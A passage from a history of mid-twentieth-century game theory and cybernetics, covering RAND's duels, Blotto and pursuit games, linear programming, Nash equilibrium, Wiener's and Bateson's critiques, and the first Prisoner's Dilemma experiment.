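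Each version fixes the ammunition, the accuracy of the guns, whether the shots can be heard, and the rule that a man who misses must keep walking. This last rule matters a great deal. Suppose that in the audible duel a man who misses may instead back away as fast as his opponent advances. The opponent's chance of hitting him then stays at t, so firing first is worth t − (1 − t)t = t². That is never negative, so each man wants to shoot before the other, and the best firing time drops from 1/2 to 0. Advice to a pilot to hold his fire until the odds are even therefore rests on the assumption that he can't break off the attack, though real pilots often can.

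### Colonel Blotto

A commander fighting over several posts has a different problem, since he must divide his forces before he knows how the enemy has divided theirs. Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game. The problem is older than RAND. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) traces it to Borel's work of 1921, and Shubik and Weber, in *Systems Defense Games*, describe his example as one in which a defender and an aggressor with equal forces fight over three points. They credit the statistician John Tukey and others with generalising it.

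Suppose Blotto has 4 units, his enemy has 3, and there are two posts. Whoever sends more units to a post wins it and scores one point plus one for each enemy unit there. The loser loses the same number of points, and a tie scores zero. The table shows Blotto's total score.

| Blotto sends | Enemy (3,0) | Enemy (0,3) | Enemy (2,1) | Enemy (1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,4) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
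| (3,1) | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1,3) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (2,2) | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

For example, when Blotto plays (4,0) against (2,1), he scores 3 points for winning the first post and capturing two units, and −1 for losing the undefended second post.

The posts are interchangeable, so Blotto can play (4,0) and (0,4) with the same probability p and (2,2) with probability r. His average payoff is 4p − 2r if the enemy concentrates and 3p + 2r if the enemy splits. These are equal when p = 4r, and since 2p + r = 1, he plays each concentrated plan with probability 4/9 and (2,2) with probability 1/9. He then averages 14/9 whatever the enemy does.

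The enemy can limit Blotto to that by playing (2,1) and (1,2) with probability 4/9 each and (3,0) and (0,3) with probability 1/18 each. Against this mixture, (3,1) and (1,3) earn Blotto only 12/9, so he never uses them. The stronger side should therefore usually mass its whole force at one post chosen at random, while the weaker side should usually split its force.

At RAND, Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, made the forces infinitely divisible and allowed any number of hills to attack, each with its own value. The Air Force again paid for the work. The military question was how to spread a limited force over many targets. Berkovitz and Dresher (1959), in *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War*, later took up the same question for an air campaign, where planes had to be divided in each strike among attacking enemy air forces, defending against them and supporting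 troops on the ground.

The Blotto table fixes the number of units, the value of each post and, just as importantly, what each side knows. If Blotto could see the enemy's deployment first, he would score 4 against a concentrated enemy and 3 against a split one. The enemy would therefore split, and Blotto would get 3 instead of 14/9. A scout would thus add 13/9 to his score, almost as much as he expects to get without one, but the model includes a scout only if the theorist adds one.

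### Pursuit

The RAND mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied games in which both sides make decisions continuously, rather than once as in duels and Blotto games. His best-known example, from a RAND paper of 1951, is the homicidal chauffeur. The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* describes a driver trying to run over a pedestrian in an empty car park. The car is faster, but the pedestrian, who can only hope to delay capture until help arrives, can turn more sharply. A missile chasing a slower but more agile aircraft poses much the same problem.

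Isaacs worked backwards from the capture. Let V be the time that capture takes from a given position if both play as well as possible. The driver steers so as to reduce V as fast as he can, the pedestrian runs so as to slow its fall, and under best play V falls by exactly one second per second. If x stands for the position, with coordinates xᵢ, this gives

min over the driver's steering of max over the pedestrian's direction of Σ (∂V/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dt) = −1.

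One can trace the best paths back in time from the positions where the car has just caught the pedestrian. When the pedestrian stands close beside the car, inside its turning circle, the driver may first have to drive away from him to get room to turn.

Isaacs also worked on gunnery. *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion* deals with what he calls one of the most classic of military problems, aiming at a moving target that manoeuvres to spoil the marksman's prediction. In his model the marksman has no optimal strategy. He does have an "ideal" one, and any strategy that comes close to the best possible result must lie close to it. Von Neumann's theorem of 1928 guarantees an optimal strategy only for finite games, and the marksman has infinitely many plans to choose from.

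The Air Force also paid for research on pursuit games. The first four chapters of Isaacs's book, *Differential games* (1965), are revised versions of his RAND memoranda. The rules of each game specify the players' speeds, their turning circles and what counts as capture. In the game where a driver chases a pedestrian around a car park, there are no obstacles to hide behind.

### Linear programming

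The Air Force problem behind Dantzig's linear programming had no enemy in it.

Suppose an officer is loading a ship with crates of ammunition, worth 3 points each, and crates of food, worth 2. An ammunition crate weighs 2 tons and a food crate 1 ton, and each takes up one unit of space. The ship can carry 8 tons and has 5 units of space. With x crates of ammunition and y of food, he wants to make 3x + 2y as large as possible, subject to

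2x + y ≤ 8 and x + y ≤ 5.

His best load is 3 crates of ammunition and 2 of food, worth 13 points.

We now price each ton at u and each unit of space at w, high enough that no crate is worth more than the capacity it uses. This requires 2u + w ≥ 3 and u + w ≥ 2. Under these conditions, the price of the whole ship, 8u + 5w, is lowest at u = w = 1, where it equals 13. Since no load is worth more than the capacity it uses, no load can be worth more than 13.

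The pricing problem is the *dual* of the loading problem, and the duality theorem states that whenever the loading problem has a best solution, its dual has one too and the two figures are equal. This is very like the minimax theorem, and the resemblance is exact. In the first game of this history, the row player won 3 or −1 in row 1 and −2 or 1 in row 2. To find his best mixture, he can choose probabilities p₁ and p₂, adding up to 1, that make v as large as possible subject to

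3p₁ − 2p₂ ≥ v and −p₁ + p₂ ≥ v.

This is a linear program. Its dual is the column player's problem of keeping the row player's expected payoff as low as possible, and both have an optimal value of 1/7. Every finite two-person zero-sum game can be written as a pair of linear programs in the same way.

Gale, Kuhn and Tucker published their results on the connection between games and linear programs in 1951. In the same year, Dantzig published a proof in the other direction, from programs to games. He built a symmetric game from the numbers in a linear program. An optimal strategy for this game yields the program's best plan and prices, provided the strategy gives one particular option a positive probability.

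The link was also useful in practice, because Dantzig's simplex method could compute the best mixture of strategies, which von Neumann had proved to exist without giving a good way to find it. The new computers could now solve games of a useful size. Shubik got time on one of them, the Johnniac, to solve a game with 17 strategies on each side for his thesis on price competition between two firms.

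Neither the Air Force nor the Navy, which paid for the Princeton project, had asked for a theorem about zero-sum games. The duality theorem takes the possible crates, their values and the ship's limits as given, so the planner's options are as fixed as a card player's in von Neumann's theory. But the planner can rely on his list more safely, because he has no opponent trying to upset his plan.

### Trees and what the players know

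A game tree shows who moves when and who knows what, which von Neumann's table leaves out. Harold Kuhn gave exact rules for drawing such trees in *Extensive Games* (1950) and a longer paper of 1953. At some forks, chance picks the branch with fixed probabilities. Each of a player's forks belongs to an *information set*, a group of forks he cannot tell apart when he has to move. All the forks in an information set must offer the same options, or the player could use the options to tell them apart. No play of the game may pass through the same information set twice. A player's strategy specifies one option for each of his information sets.

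MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) still introduces trees and information sets with Kuhn's own example, a tiny version of poker. The deck contains a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and get one card. The first player may bet another chip or pass, and if he passes, the second player may bet. A player facing a bet either calls, by matching the chip, or folds. The first player may have to choose twice, and he may hold any of three cards, so he has six information sets and 2⁶ = 64 strategies.

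If the first player passes, the second should always bet with the king and should bet with the jack one time in three. A first player with the queen must then put in 1 chip to win the 3 already there, so calling breaks even when one bet in four is a bluff. The second player is equally likely to hold the king or the jack, so he reaches that proportion by betting the jack a third as often as the king. If he bluffs less, the first player should always fold the queen, and if he bluffs more, the first player should always call with it. With best play on both sides, the first player loses an eighteenth of a chip per deal on average.

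In this example, a mixed strategy over the 64 plans needs 64 probabilities, but a player who makes a separate random choice at each information set needs only six. Kuhn showed that the player loses nothing by doing this if he has *perfect recall*, meaning that he never forgets what he knew or did earlier. Individual players usually have perfect recall. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, however, treated a pair of bridge partners as one player, and that player "forgets" one hand when playing from the other.

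Kuhn had been part of Tucker's Navy project since 1948, and the Navy is the most likely source of money for this work too, though it is hard to find a naval question in it. Luce and Raiffa (1954), in *A Survey of the Theory of Games*, remark that few situations other than parlour games come in the form of a tree. They point out that two sequences of moves in chess can lead to the same position, yet the tree treats the results as different forks. They also note that nobody had represented an economic situation as a tree, apparently because the timing of a business decision can matter as much as the decision itself, while a parlour game has a fixed order of moves.

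A game tree shows that the rules are assumed to be fixed, because all a player can learn during play is which part of the tree he is in.

### Nash's equilibrium

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had approached games with three or more players through alliances, whereas Nash assumed that there were none. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which is about a page long, he considered any finite number of players, each with a finite list of strategies, and dropped the condition that the payoffs add up to zero. A combination of strategies contains one for each player, and mixed strategies are allowed. One combination *counters* another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, so no player can gain by changing his strategy alone.

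Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. His first proof used a fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, at David Gale's suggestion. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) he gave another proof, which he considered much better, based on an older theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer. Brouwer's theorem states that any continuous transformation of a solid region, such as a ball or a block, into itself leaves at least one point where it is. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must touch the diagonal.

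The set of all combinations of mixed strategies is a region of this kind, so Nash needed a transformation that leaves a combination alone only if it is an equilibrium. For each of a player's options, let φ be the amount by which the option would beat his present mixture, or 0 if it would not. Each option then gets the new probability

(old probability + φ) / (1 + the sum of all his φ's).

Each player shifts some probability towards any option that would do better than his current average payoff. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a combination of strategies that this adjustment leaves unchanged. In that combination, at least one of the options a player uses does no better than his average, so the adjustment adds no probability to it. If any other option did better than the average, this option's probability would shrink. It does not shrink, so he has no better option.

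In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies. In other games the two can differ, as one of Nash's examples shows. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column α | Column β |
|---|---|---|
| Row a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| Row b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

The game has three equilibria. One is (a, α), which the column player prefers, and another is (b, β), which the row player prefers. In the third, the row player plays a with probability 1/4, the column player plays α with probability 3/8, and each gets −1/4 on average.

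A cautious row player who wants the best guarantee should play a with probability 3/4, which gives him an average of −1/4 against either column. The equilibrium mixture also gives him −1/4, but only if the column player keeps to his own equilibrium mixture. If the column player switches to α, which leaves his own average unchanged, the row player's average falls to −11/4. Unlike the cautious mixture, which depends on the row player's own payoffs, the equilibrium mixture depends on the column player's payoffs, because its purpose is to leave the column player indifferent.

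A player therefore needs a reason to expect a particular equilibrium. If the row player hopes for (b, β) and the column player for (a, α), they end up with b and α, and both lose. Nash called a game *solvable* only when any combination of the players' strategies from different equilibria is also an equilibrium. Two-person zero-sum games meet this condition, but his example does not. He notes that "empirical tests" of the example tended towards (a, α), though his theory does not explain why.

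Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, argues that the main difference from von Neumann is that a Nash player has to anticipate his opponent's move correctly, whereas a minimax player does not have to foresee it. Nash offered one explanation of how players could reach equilibrium in a section of his doctoral thesis that he left out of the published version. He supposed that each position in the game had a large population of people who played repeatedly against randomly chosen partners and learned which strategies worked well. If the share of people using each strategy becomes stable, the shares can form an equilibrium. The players then do not need to know the whole game, and only the theorist has to know the fixed list of strategies available to them.

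In a zero-sum game, an extra option can never hurt the player who gets it, but in the non-zero-sum games that Nash's theory also covers, it can. A borrower who must repay will get his loan. If he could keep the money instead, a lender who knows this will refuse, leaving the borrower worse off. A lender who has not thought of that option will make the loan and lose the money. Even with the same payoffs, the result depends on whether both players have the same options in mind.

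Nash thanks the Atomic Energy Commission for supporting him in 1949 and 1950. The commission ran the American nuclear weapons programme, but the paper has no nuclear content. His chief application is a three-man poker game that he solved with Shapley. Each player holds a single card, high or low, and they bet in turn. In the only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card 31 per cent of the time and never bluffs. If nobody has opened, the third player bluffs on a low card 64 per cent of the time. The third player comes out ahead and the other two lose. Nash suggested a more realistic poker game as the obvious next step.

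Von Neumann did not much like Nash's equilibrium concept. Shubik recalls telling him on a train in about 1952 that it might be valuable in economics, and von Neumann replied that a cooperative theory made more social sense. Shubik had recognised the concept as a wide generalisation of the French economist Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century work on competing firms. Most economists were slower to take it up. According to Giocoli, a study of citations between 1966 and 1983 found only 63 to Nash's 1950 paper.

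Nash also proposed a way to bring alliances back. The theorist writes the negotiations into the game, so that offers and threats become moves in a larger game without alliances, and then looks for that game's equilibria. The same device turned a vote on the stakes into a move, and it has the same limit here, since it covers only the kinds of negotiation that the theorist can list. Luce and Raiffa quote an objection by J. C. C. McKinsey, a logician at RAND, that such moves can hardly reflect the "infinite variety" of real bargaining. The theorist also has to decide who speaks first, which may give one side an advantage that it would not have in real negotiations.

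### Military problems and mathematical ones

Military terminology is a poor guide to where a result came from. The Colonel Blotto problem is framed as a military contest but came from Borel, while linear programming has no such framing, although it began with military planning. RAND's mathematicians worked on card games as well as aircraft. In 1949 Bellman and Blackwell wrote *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing* as well as their bomber paper, and McKinsey's RAND textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (1952), covers chess, bridge and poker alongside military strategy.

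The military problems did change the mathematics by bringing continuous choices to the fore. Parlour games offer a finite number of choices, whereas a pilot can fire at any instant and a ship can steer in any direction. Borel had considered continuous choices before the war, but duels and pursuit made them urgent, and the theorem of 1928 did not guarantee a solution for such games. In 1951 Shapley wrote a RAND report just to prove that a certain kind of noisy duel has a value. Nash and Kuhn were not working on combat problems and stayed with finite games, where they could prove results that held for every finite game.

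Most work in these years dealt with two-player games. Luce and Raiffa, who wrote their survey at Columbia under a Navy contract, count fewer than twenty papers on games with more players in the ten years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. They attribute the sustained interest in game theory largely to RAND, but they attribute the neglect of larger games to other causes, namely the link between two-person games and linear programming, the uses of two-person games in statistics, the more advanced mathematics of the two-person theory, and dissatisfaction with the theory of coalitions.

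The fixed-rules assumption also suited the comparison of proposed weapons, which was the aim of Caywood and Thomas (1955) in *Applications of Game Theory in Fighter Versus Bomber Combat*. An analyst could compute how a weapon would perform only by assuming certain tactics, and either side could easily change its tactics. With game theory, the analyst could treat both sides as choosing their tactics rationally while the weapons stayed the same. This is sensible for a single air battle, since planes can't be redesigned during it. The rules then cover the equipment and the strategies cover its use, much as they had for the wartime analysts.

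The choices available to each player are harder to specify over a longer period. Luce and Raiffa cite the duel, in which the fuel supply limits how long the fight can last, as one of the simplest military cases that fits the theory. In many important military situations, they write, the range of choices is "not usually well specified", which seems to prevent a game-theoretic analysis. They make the point more sharply about business, where a new invention may open "a whole new range of activities" to one producer tomorrow, in which case the strategy sets cannot be specified even in principle.

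They reply that a physical prediction also fails if somebody changes the conditions under which it was made, and that social scientists should not expect more of a theory than engineers do. This is a fair defence of limited predictions, but it is weaker for a theory of conflict, because an enemy has a motive to look for the option the analyst left out, as the Germans had when they fitted radar receivers to their submarines.

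## Cybernetics and its objections to game theory, 1946 to 1964

Luce and Raiffa defended the fixed list of strategies as a normal limit on any prediction. Some years earlier, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had worked out a description of purposeful behaviour that needs no such list. He called the field cybernetics, from the Greek word for steersman. Wiener had worked with von Neumann during the war, before he and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson began to criticise game theory.

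### Correcting a course

Suppose a ship is 8 degrees off course, and an automatic pilot measures the error once a minute and turns the ship back by half of it. The error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If a gust then pushes the ship 6 degrees off course, the automatic pilot halves that error too, although its designer never thought about gusts. Engineers call this *feedback*. The difference between what a system is doing and what it should be doing goes back into the system and changes what it does next.

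In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener gives the example of picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this takes. A person decides to pick it up, and continuous signals from his eyes and muscles show how far he still has to go.

Too much correction is as bad as too little. If the automatic pilot turned the ship back by two and a half times the error, 8 degrees to one side would become 12 to the other, then 18, then 27. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot like this when they reached for something. Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, which often follows an injury to the cerebellum. In 1946 he and Wiener fixed a cat's thigh muscle to a lever and loaded it until a tap set off rhythmic contractions. Engineers could already calculate how fast an overcorrecting machine swings back and forth. Their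 methods gave about 13.9 contractions a second for the cat, and most of the observed rates lay between 12 and 17.

A captain who followed von Neumann would list, before leaving harbour, every wind and current he might meet and write down what to do about each. This differs less than it seems from the instruction "turn back by half the error", which also tells the helmsman what to do in every situation. If someone can list all the possible errors, that instruction is one of the captain's strategies. But the captain has to know much more than the designer of the automatic pilot, who needs only a course, a compass and a rate of correction.

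The automatic pilot has its own weakness. Unlike the wind, an enemy might learn how it corrects its course and time his pushes to do the most damage. The automatic pilot also has no way to check whether its course is the right one.

### The enemy pilot

Wiener came to study feedback through his work on anti-aircraft guns. A plane flying at 300 miles an hour covers 1⅔ miles in the 20 seconds a shell might take to reach it, so the gunner has to aim ahead of the plane. Early in the war, Wiener and Bigelow looked for a way to predict a plane's curved flight path from its earlier movements.

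Wiener briefly considered the pilot as a game theorist would. If the pilot used his chances like a "good poker player", he could change his position so much that the gunner would have little hope, except with a very wasteful barrage. But a real pilot is less free than that. A sudden turn can make him black out or break up the plane, his controls take time to act, and under fire he will probably do what he was trained to do. Wiener therefore treated the flight path as a series of positions with statistical regularities. If f(t) is the position at time t and the shell takes α seconds, his method predicts f(t + α) from the earlier positions in the way that makes the average of

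(f(t + α) − prediction)²

as small as possible.

A simpler case shows how statistical prediction differs from game theory. Suppose the pilot can break left or right and the gunner has to guess which. If pilots break left 70 per cent of the time, a gunner who always aims left is right 70 per cent of the time. A minimax gunner tosses a coin and is right half the time, whatever the pilots do. The gunner who relies on the statistics does better until the pilots notice that he always aims left. They can then all break right, and his guess will be wrong every time.

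Warren Weaver's wartime research group circulated the results as a secret document. Conditions at the guns did not justify special equipment for predicting curves, but the government used the mathematics to smooth data.

The historian Peter Galison, in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), traces the cybernetic view of human beings to this project. On his reading, Wiener first saw the enemy pilot and his plane as a single self-correcting machine, then came to see the gunner on his own side that way, and finally people in general. Galison groups cybernetics with operations research and game theory as sciences that took shape around a calculating enemy.

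Wiener's account supports much of this. He writes that the gunner is an essential part of the gun's control system, so its designers have to describe him mathematically, and that they would like to describe the pilot the same way. He and Rosenblueth had wanted for years to work together on problems between their fields, but he calls the war the "deciding factor" in what they chose. The central idea of cybernetics therefore came more directly from work on a weapon than game theory's did, since von Neumann proved his theorem long before any armed force took an interest. Military origins alone can't explain why game theory uses a fixed list of options, because cybernetics also had military origins and didn't use such a list.

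### The Macy conferences

In the winter of 1943–44, Wiener and von Neumann called a meeting at Princeton for engineers, physiologists and mathematicians interested in computing machines and the nervous system. The participants became the core of a series of conferences in New York, which Monoskop's *Cybernetics* dates to 1946–53. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for the conferences, and Warren McCulloch, who studied the organisation of the brain, chaired them. About twenty people met for two days at a time to give informal papers, argue and eat together.

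Bateson had heard McCulloch and Bigelow talk excitedly about feedback at an earlier Macy meeting in 1942. Bateson (1972) recalls in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* that he asked the foundation for a conference on the subject after the war and learned that it had just arranged one. Margaret Mead, his wife and fellow anthropologist, came too, as did the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Heinrich Klüver, the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop and an expert on ants, T. C. Schneirla. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who had written *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* together, both belonged to the circle, and Morgenstern advised it on economics.

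The first conference, in the spring of 1946, consisted largely of lessons from people who had been at Princeton. Von Neumann spoke about computing machines and explained his theory of games. The participants also arranged a smaller meeting to explain the mathematics in simple language to those who knew less of it. The foundation published transcripts only from the sixth conference on, so the best evidence of how the group understood von Neumann is what Wiener and Bateson wrote later.

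Bateson and Mead wanted Wiener to apply his ideas to society, which they thought urgently needed them. He refused because statistical prediction needs long records made under nearly constant conditions, and such records rarely exist for society. He writes that there is little use in putting figures on the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process into one table. Such an invention can undermine Wiener's own theory, which requires the future to behave statistically like the past, as much as von Neumann's, which requires a complete list of options.

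### Ruthless players and broken alliances

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener first uses game theory to argue against the belief, held by many Americans, that free competition keeps the economy steady. They thought it worked like *homeostasis*, the physiologists' term for the way a living body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. Wiener replies that the market is a game, much like Monopoly, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory applies to it. The theory describes what happens between "perfectly intelligent, perfectly ruthless operators". When there are many of them, they form coalitions, which usually end in betrayal. If the traders grow tired of this and agree to live in peace, the biggest reward goes to whoever picks the right moment to break the agreement. Wiener concludes that the market has "no homeostasis whatever".

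Wiener then criticizes the idea of the player himself as "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts". He argues that large numbers of clever and unprincipled people seldom play together, because they make more money out of fools. A fool doesn't calculate his own interest, and Wiener thinks that opinion polls and audience ratings can make him about as predictable as a rat in a maze. But he adds that no one is entirely a fool or a knave. In a small town, people look after the unfortunate, and a man who keeps cheating his neighbours will find their disapproval so oppressive that he has to leave. Ruthless people do best in large societies, where the rich can buy privacy and own the newspapers.

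These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If nobody is like von Neumann's player, the fact that coalitions of such players break up proves little about real markets. Wiener could answer that people act more like the ruthless player in a large market than in a village, but then the theory describes the market fairly well.

Wiener also leaves out part of the theory. When three players divide a unit of money, von Neumann and Morgenstern do find stable arrangements, which hold as long as people accept a convention. Wiener's small town, with its public opinion, looks like one of their standards of behaviour. But he can explain how the standard survives, which they could not. The neighbours notice when someone departs from it and correct him, as the automatic pilot corrects the ship's course.

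In a chapter he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener also complains that von Neumann's player is too cautious because he treats every opponent as a perfect master. Napoleon beat the Austrians in Italy partly because he knew their military thinking was rigid and traditional. Nelson knew that his enemies' fleets lacked the experience of his own. Wiener thinks Nelson might still have won if he had fought them as equals, but too slowly to set up the blockade that helped bring Napoleon down.

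Wiener saw the same skill in a mongoose fighting a cobra. The mongoose makes a series of feints, each a little earlier in relation to the snake's strike, until it can bite while the snake is stretched out and unable to recover. The snake treats every strike as a separate event, whereas the mongoose uses what has happened earlier in the fight. (Wiener had watched one such fight and some films, and he does not guarantee his interpretation.)

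A game theorist can accept all of this. A minimax player needs no opinion about his opponent, but he can act on one when he has good evidence for it, as Napoleon did. Wiener's doubts about perfectly intelligent players have more force against Nash's theory, in which a player has to expect the others to choose well.

### Machines that play war

Wiener's best evidence that nobody plays as von Neumann's theory prescribes came from chess. A complete plan for chess exists, but no person or computer could work it out. In a note at the end of *Cybernetics*, Wiener suggests a machine that looks two or three moves ahead, scores the resulting positions and assumes that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the machine. This is von Neumann's minimax applied to a few moves, although Wiener found such reasoning unrealistic in people.

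Wiener was more interested in machines that learned. In his 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he writes that game theory may suggest how real game-playing machines work but does not describe them. His main example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. As Wiener explains it, such a machine scores a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and the freedom to move, each with its own weight. It then reviews its past games and changes the weights to favour what has led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Samuel's program could beat him fairly consistently, although he improved with practice and overtook it again.

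In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener argues that the builder of such a machine should put in the rules of chess as constraints that learning cannot alter. Otherwise the machine might "change without notice" into one that does something else. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he adds that a machine can learn a game only if there is a clear test of success. He compares a game without such a test to the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules, so winning means nothing and nobody can learn how to win.

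Wiener agreed with von Neumann that a game needs fixed rules, but he worried about people who treated war as that kind of game. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards a machine for judging military situations. Wiener took the suggestion seriously because he knew government agencies were already trying to apply game theory.

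He also quotes a review of *Cybernetics* that the Dominican friar Père Dubarle published in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagines a machine for governing, which would treat society as a game and make the state its best-informed player. The state could then offer everyone a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Dubarle thinks such a machine is some way off, because the rules of human affairs are incomplete and are "functions of the time", changing with what happens in the game and how the players react to it.

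This is a clear statement of what the fixed-rules assumption leaves out, published only four years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Dubarle also sees that a ruler might make the theory fit by keeping people from changing the rules. The game would become stable if most people were too ignorant to resist a skilled player, or if they willingly left their decisions to a few.

Wiener replies that the machine is far too crude to take control by itself. He is more afraid that a small group will use such machines to control everyone else, or will govern by methods that take just as little account of what people are capable of. He believes something like this is already happening on both sides of the Cold War. He writes that the Russians seem to have improved on game theory by counting on their opponents' fatigue, but admits that the evidence comes more from their actions than from their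 statements.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener asks what would happen if a learning machine decided when to launch nuclear weapons. He has no proof that the United States or Russia is considering this, but he sees no reason to rule it out. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, and it would pursue victory as the game defined it. If the definition left out the survival of its own side, the machine would give survival no weight. He compares this to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son.

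The rules of the war game would also be guesses, because no one had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Wiener wrote that armies had always prepared for the previous war, but in the past they at least had officers who had fought in it. He did not trust safety devices to make up for this lack of experience, because an engineer can design one only for a danger that somebody has already recognised.

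Wiener's own safeguard is again feedback. People usually reach their goals in stages, and at each stage they can see whether they still like where they are going, so the feedback, as he puts it, "goes through us". If a machine makes all the corrections and nobody can inspect it until it has finished, people lose the chance to stop.

These objections don't contradict any theorem. Von Neumann's mathematics gives the best strategy for whatever payoffs the modeller enters, but it provides no way to check that those payoffs are the right ones. Wiener's warning is for the people who choose the payoffs, and it becomes more serious as they hand over more of the decision.

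### Bateson and the acceptance of the rules

Bateson was more interested in what game theory might do to the people who used it. He wrote to Wiener about this on 22 September 1952, and *Schizophrenic Techniques*, an essay on cybernetics and the human sciences, quotes the letter at length. Applications of the theory, he writes, "reinforce the players' acceptance of the rules and competitive premises" and make it harder for the players to imagine any other way of dealing with each other. Bateson grants that RAND can probably give useful advice in the short run, on intercepting aircraft or outwitting hostile diplomats. In the long run, he thinks, the theory will make the diplomats more hostile and lead people to see themselves and others as "Von Neumannian robots".

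Bateson makes two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the model omits changes of rule, which is true under the definitions of 1928 and 1944. The second is that using the model discourages people from changing the rules. This is a claim about people's behaviour, and it could be false even though the first is true. The wartime submarine analysts, for instance, took the equipment as given in each calculation but still watched for changes in it. A model that included changes of rule could also do the harm Bateson feared, if using it led people to expect the worst of each other.

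Bateson explains the harm as a kind of feedback. A diplomat who has learned the theory treats his counterpart as an enemy, the counterpart responds in kind, and the diplomat concludes that the theory was right. Each round increases the hostility, just as each overcorrection increased the ship's error. In the 1930s, before he knew the word "feedback", Bateson had described similar spirals of rivalry between groups. But he gives no examples of diplomats whom game theory had made more hostile, and he introduces the long-term effects with "I suspect". Testing his suspicion would require comparing people before and after they learned the theory, or comparing them with similar people who never learned it.

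Bateson later objected that von Neumann's player cannot learn. *Schizophrenic Techniques* finds a form of this objection in a talk he gave on Bali, and he sets it out more fully in a 1964 essay, *The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication*, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. Von Neumann's player makes every calculation the game requires and always acts on the result. If he makes the right choice on the information he has but loses through bad luck, he will rightly make the same choice when the same situation comes up again. He has learned nothing from losing, and Bateson calls this *zero learning*.

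He distinguishes it from two kinds of learning that people and animals do show. In *Learning I* they correct their choices within a fixed set of alternatives, as a rat does when it learns which way to turn in a maze. In *Learning II* they may change the set of alternatives itself.

### What a game theorist can answer

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had answered part of this objection in 1944, when they wrote that a dynamic theory would be better than their static one but that nobody should attempt it before understanding the static case. Bateson agreed, writing to Wiener that von Neumann had to produce a static theory before anyone could try for a theory of change. But he questioned whether the static theory was wise "as a basis for action in a human world". The 1944 reply excuses the lack of a dynamic theory, but it does not address Bateson's worry about use, because the Air Force was asking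 for advice without waiting for one.

The other reply is that a complete plan can include learning. Suppose two players repeat the first game of this history many times. The row player can adopt this plan: "Start with the mixture of 3/7 and 4/7. After twenty rounds, switch to row 1 if my opponent has chosen column 1 at least half the time, and go back to the mixture if he stops." Against an opponent who picks his columns by tossing a coin, row 1 yields 3 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 1 per round, compared with 1/7 for the mixture. The row player has profited from experience while following a plan he wrote in full before the first round.

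The plan has the usual drawback of relying on an opponent's habits. A clever opponent can choose column 1 for twenty rounds to lure him into row 1 and then switch to column 2, so that he loses 1 each round until he changes back. A plan of this kind can also become unmanageably large. Over ten rounds, a complete plan must cover every possible sequence of earlier choices by both players, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 situations. With two options in each, there are 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ complete plans, a number with more than 105,000 digits. No player could compare them all, and Wiener's learning machine is useful because it works without doing so.

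Bateson's remark is therefore too strong if it means that von Neumann's player cannot respond to experience. A complete plan can include Learning I, but it can include Learning II only if the theorist has already listed the larger set of alternatives, and then the player is again choosing from a fixed list. If the opponent plays a third column that nobody had thought of, the plan for the repeated game has no instruction for it, however many rounds of learning it provides for. Game theorists later tried to model players who have not conceived of an option.

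Feedback does somewhat better with the third column. A player who tracks his average winnings will see them fall below 1/7, much as the submarine analysts saw their sweep rate fall. He then knows that something has changed, but he still has to find out what and work out a response.

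## The first experiments with human players, 1950 to 1962

Some of RAND's mathematicians ran experiments to find out how real people play games. Wiener and Bateson had opinions on the question, but neither had tested them experimentally. Roth (1993) points out in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that game theory was well suited to the laboratory because it specifies exactly what the players can do, what they know and what they stand to gain. An experimenter can reproduce these conditions in a room, pay people according to the payoff table and compare their choices with the prediction.

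### A hundred rounds for pennies

In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood asked two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play the following game a hundred times. The payoffs are in cents, with the row player's first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

The players could communicate only through their choices. In a single round, whatever the other does, the row player earns more with row 2 and the column player earns more with column 1. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore row 2 and column 1, which pays the row player 0 and the column player ½. Both would earn more with row 1 and column 2, which pays ½ and 1. Psychologists and economists now call row 1 and column 2 *cooperating* and the other two choices *defecting*.

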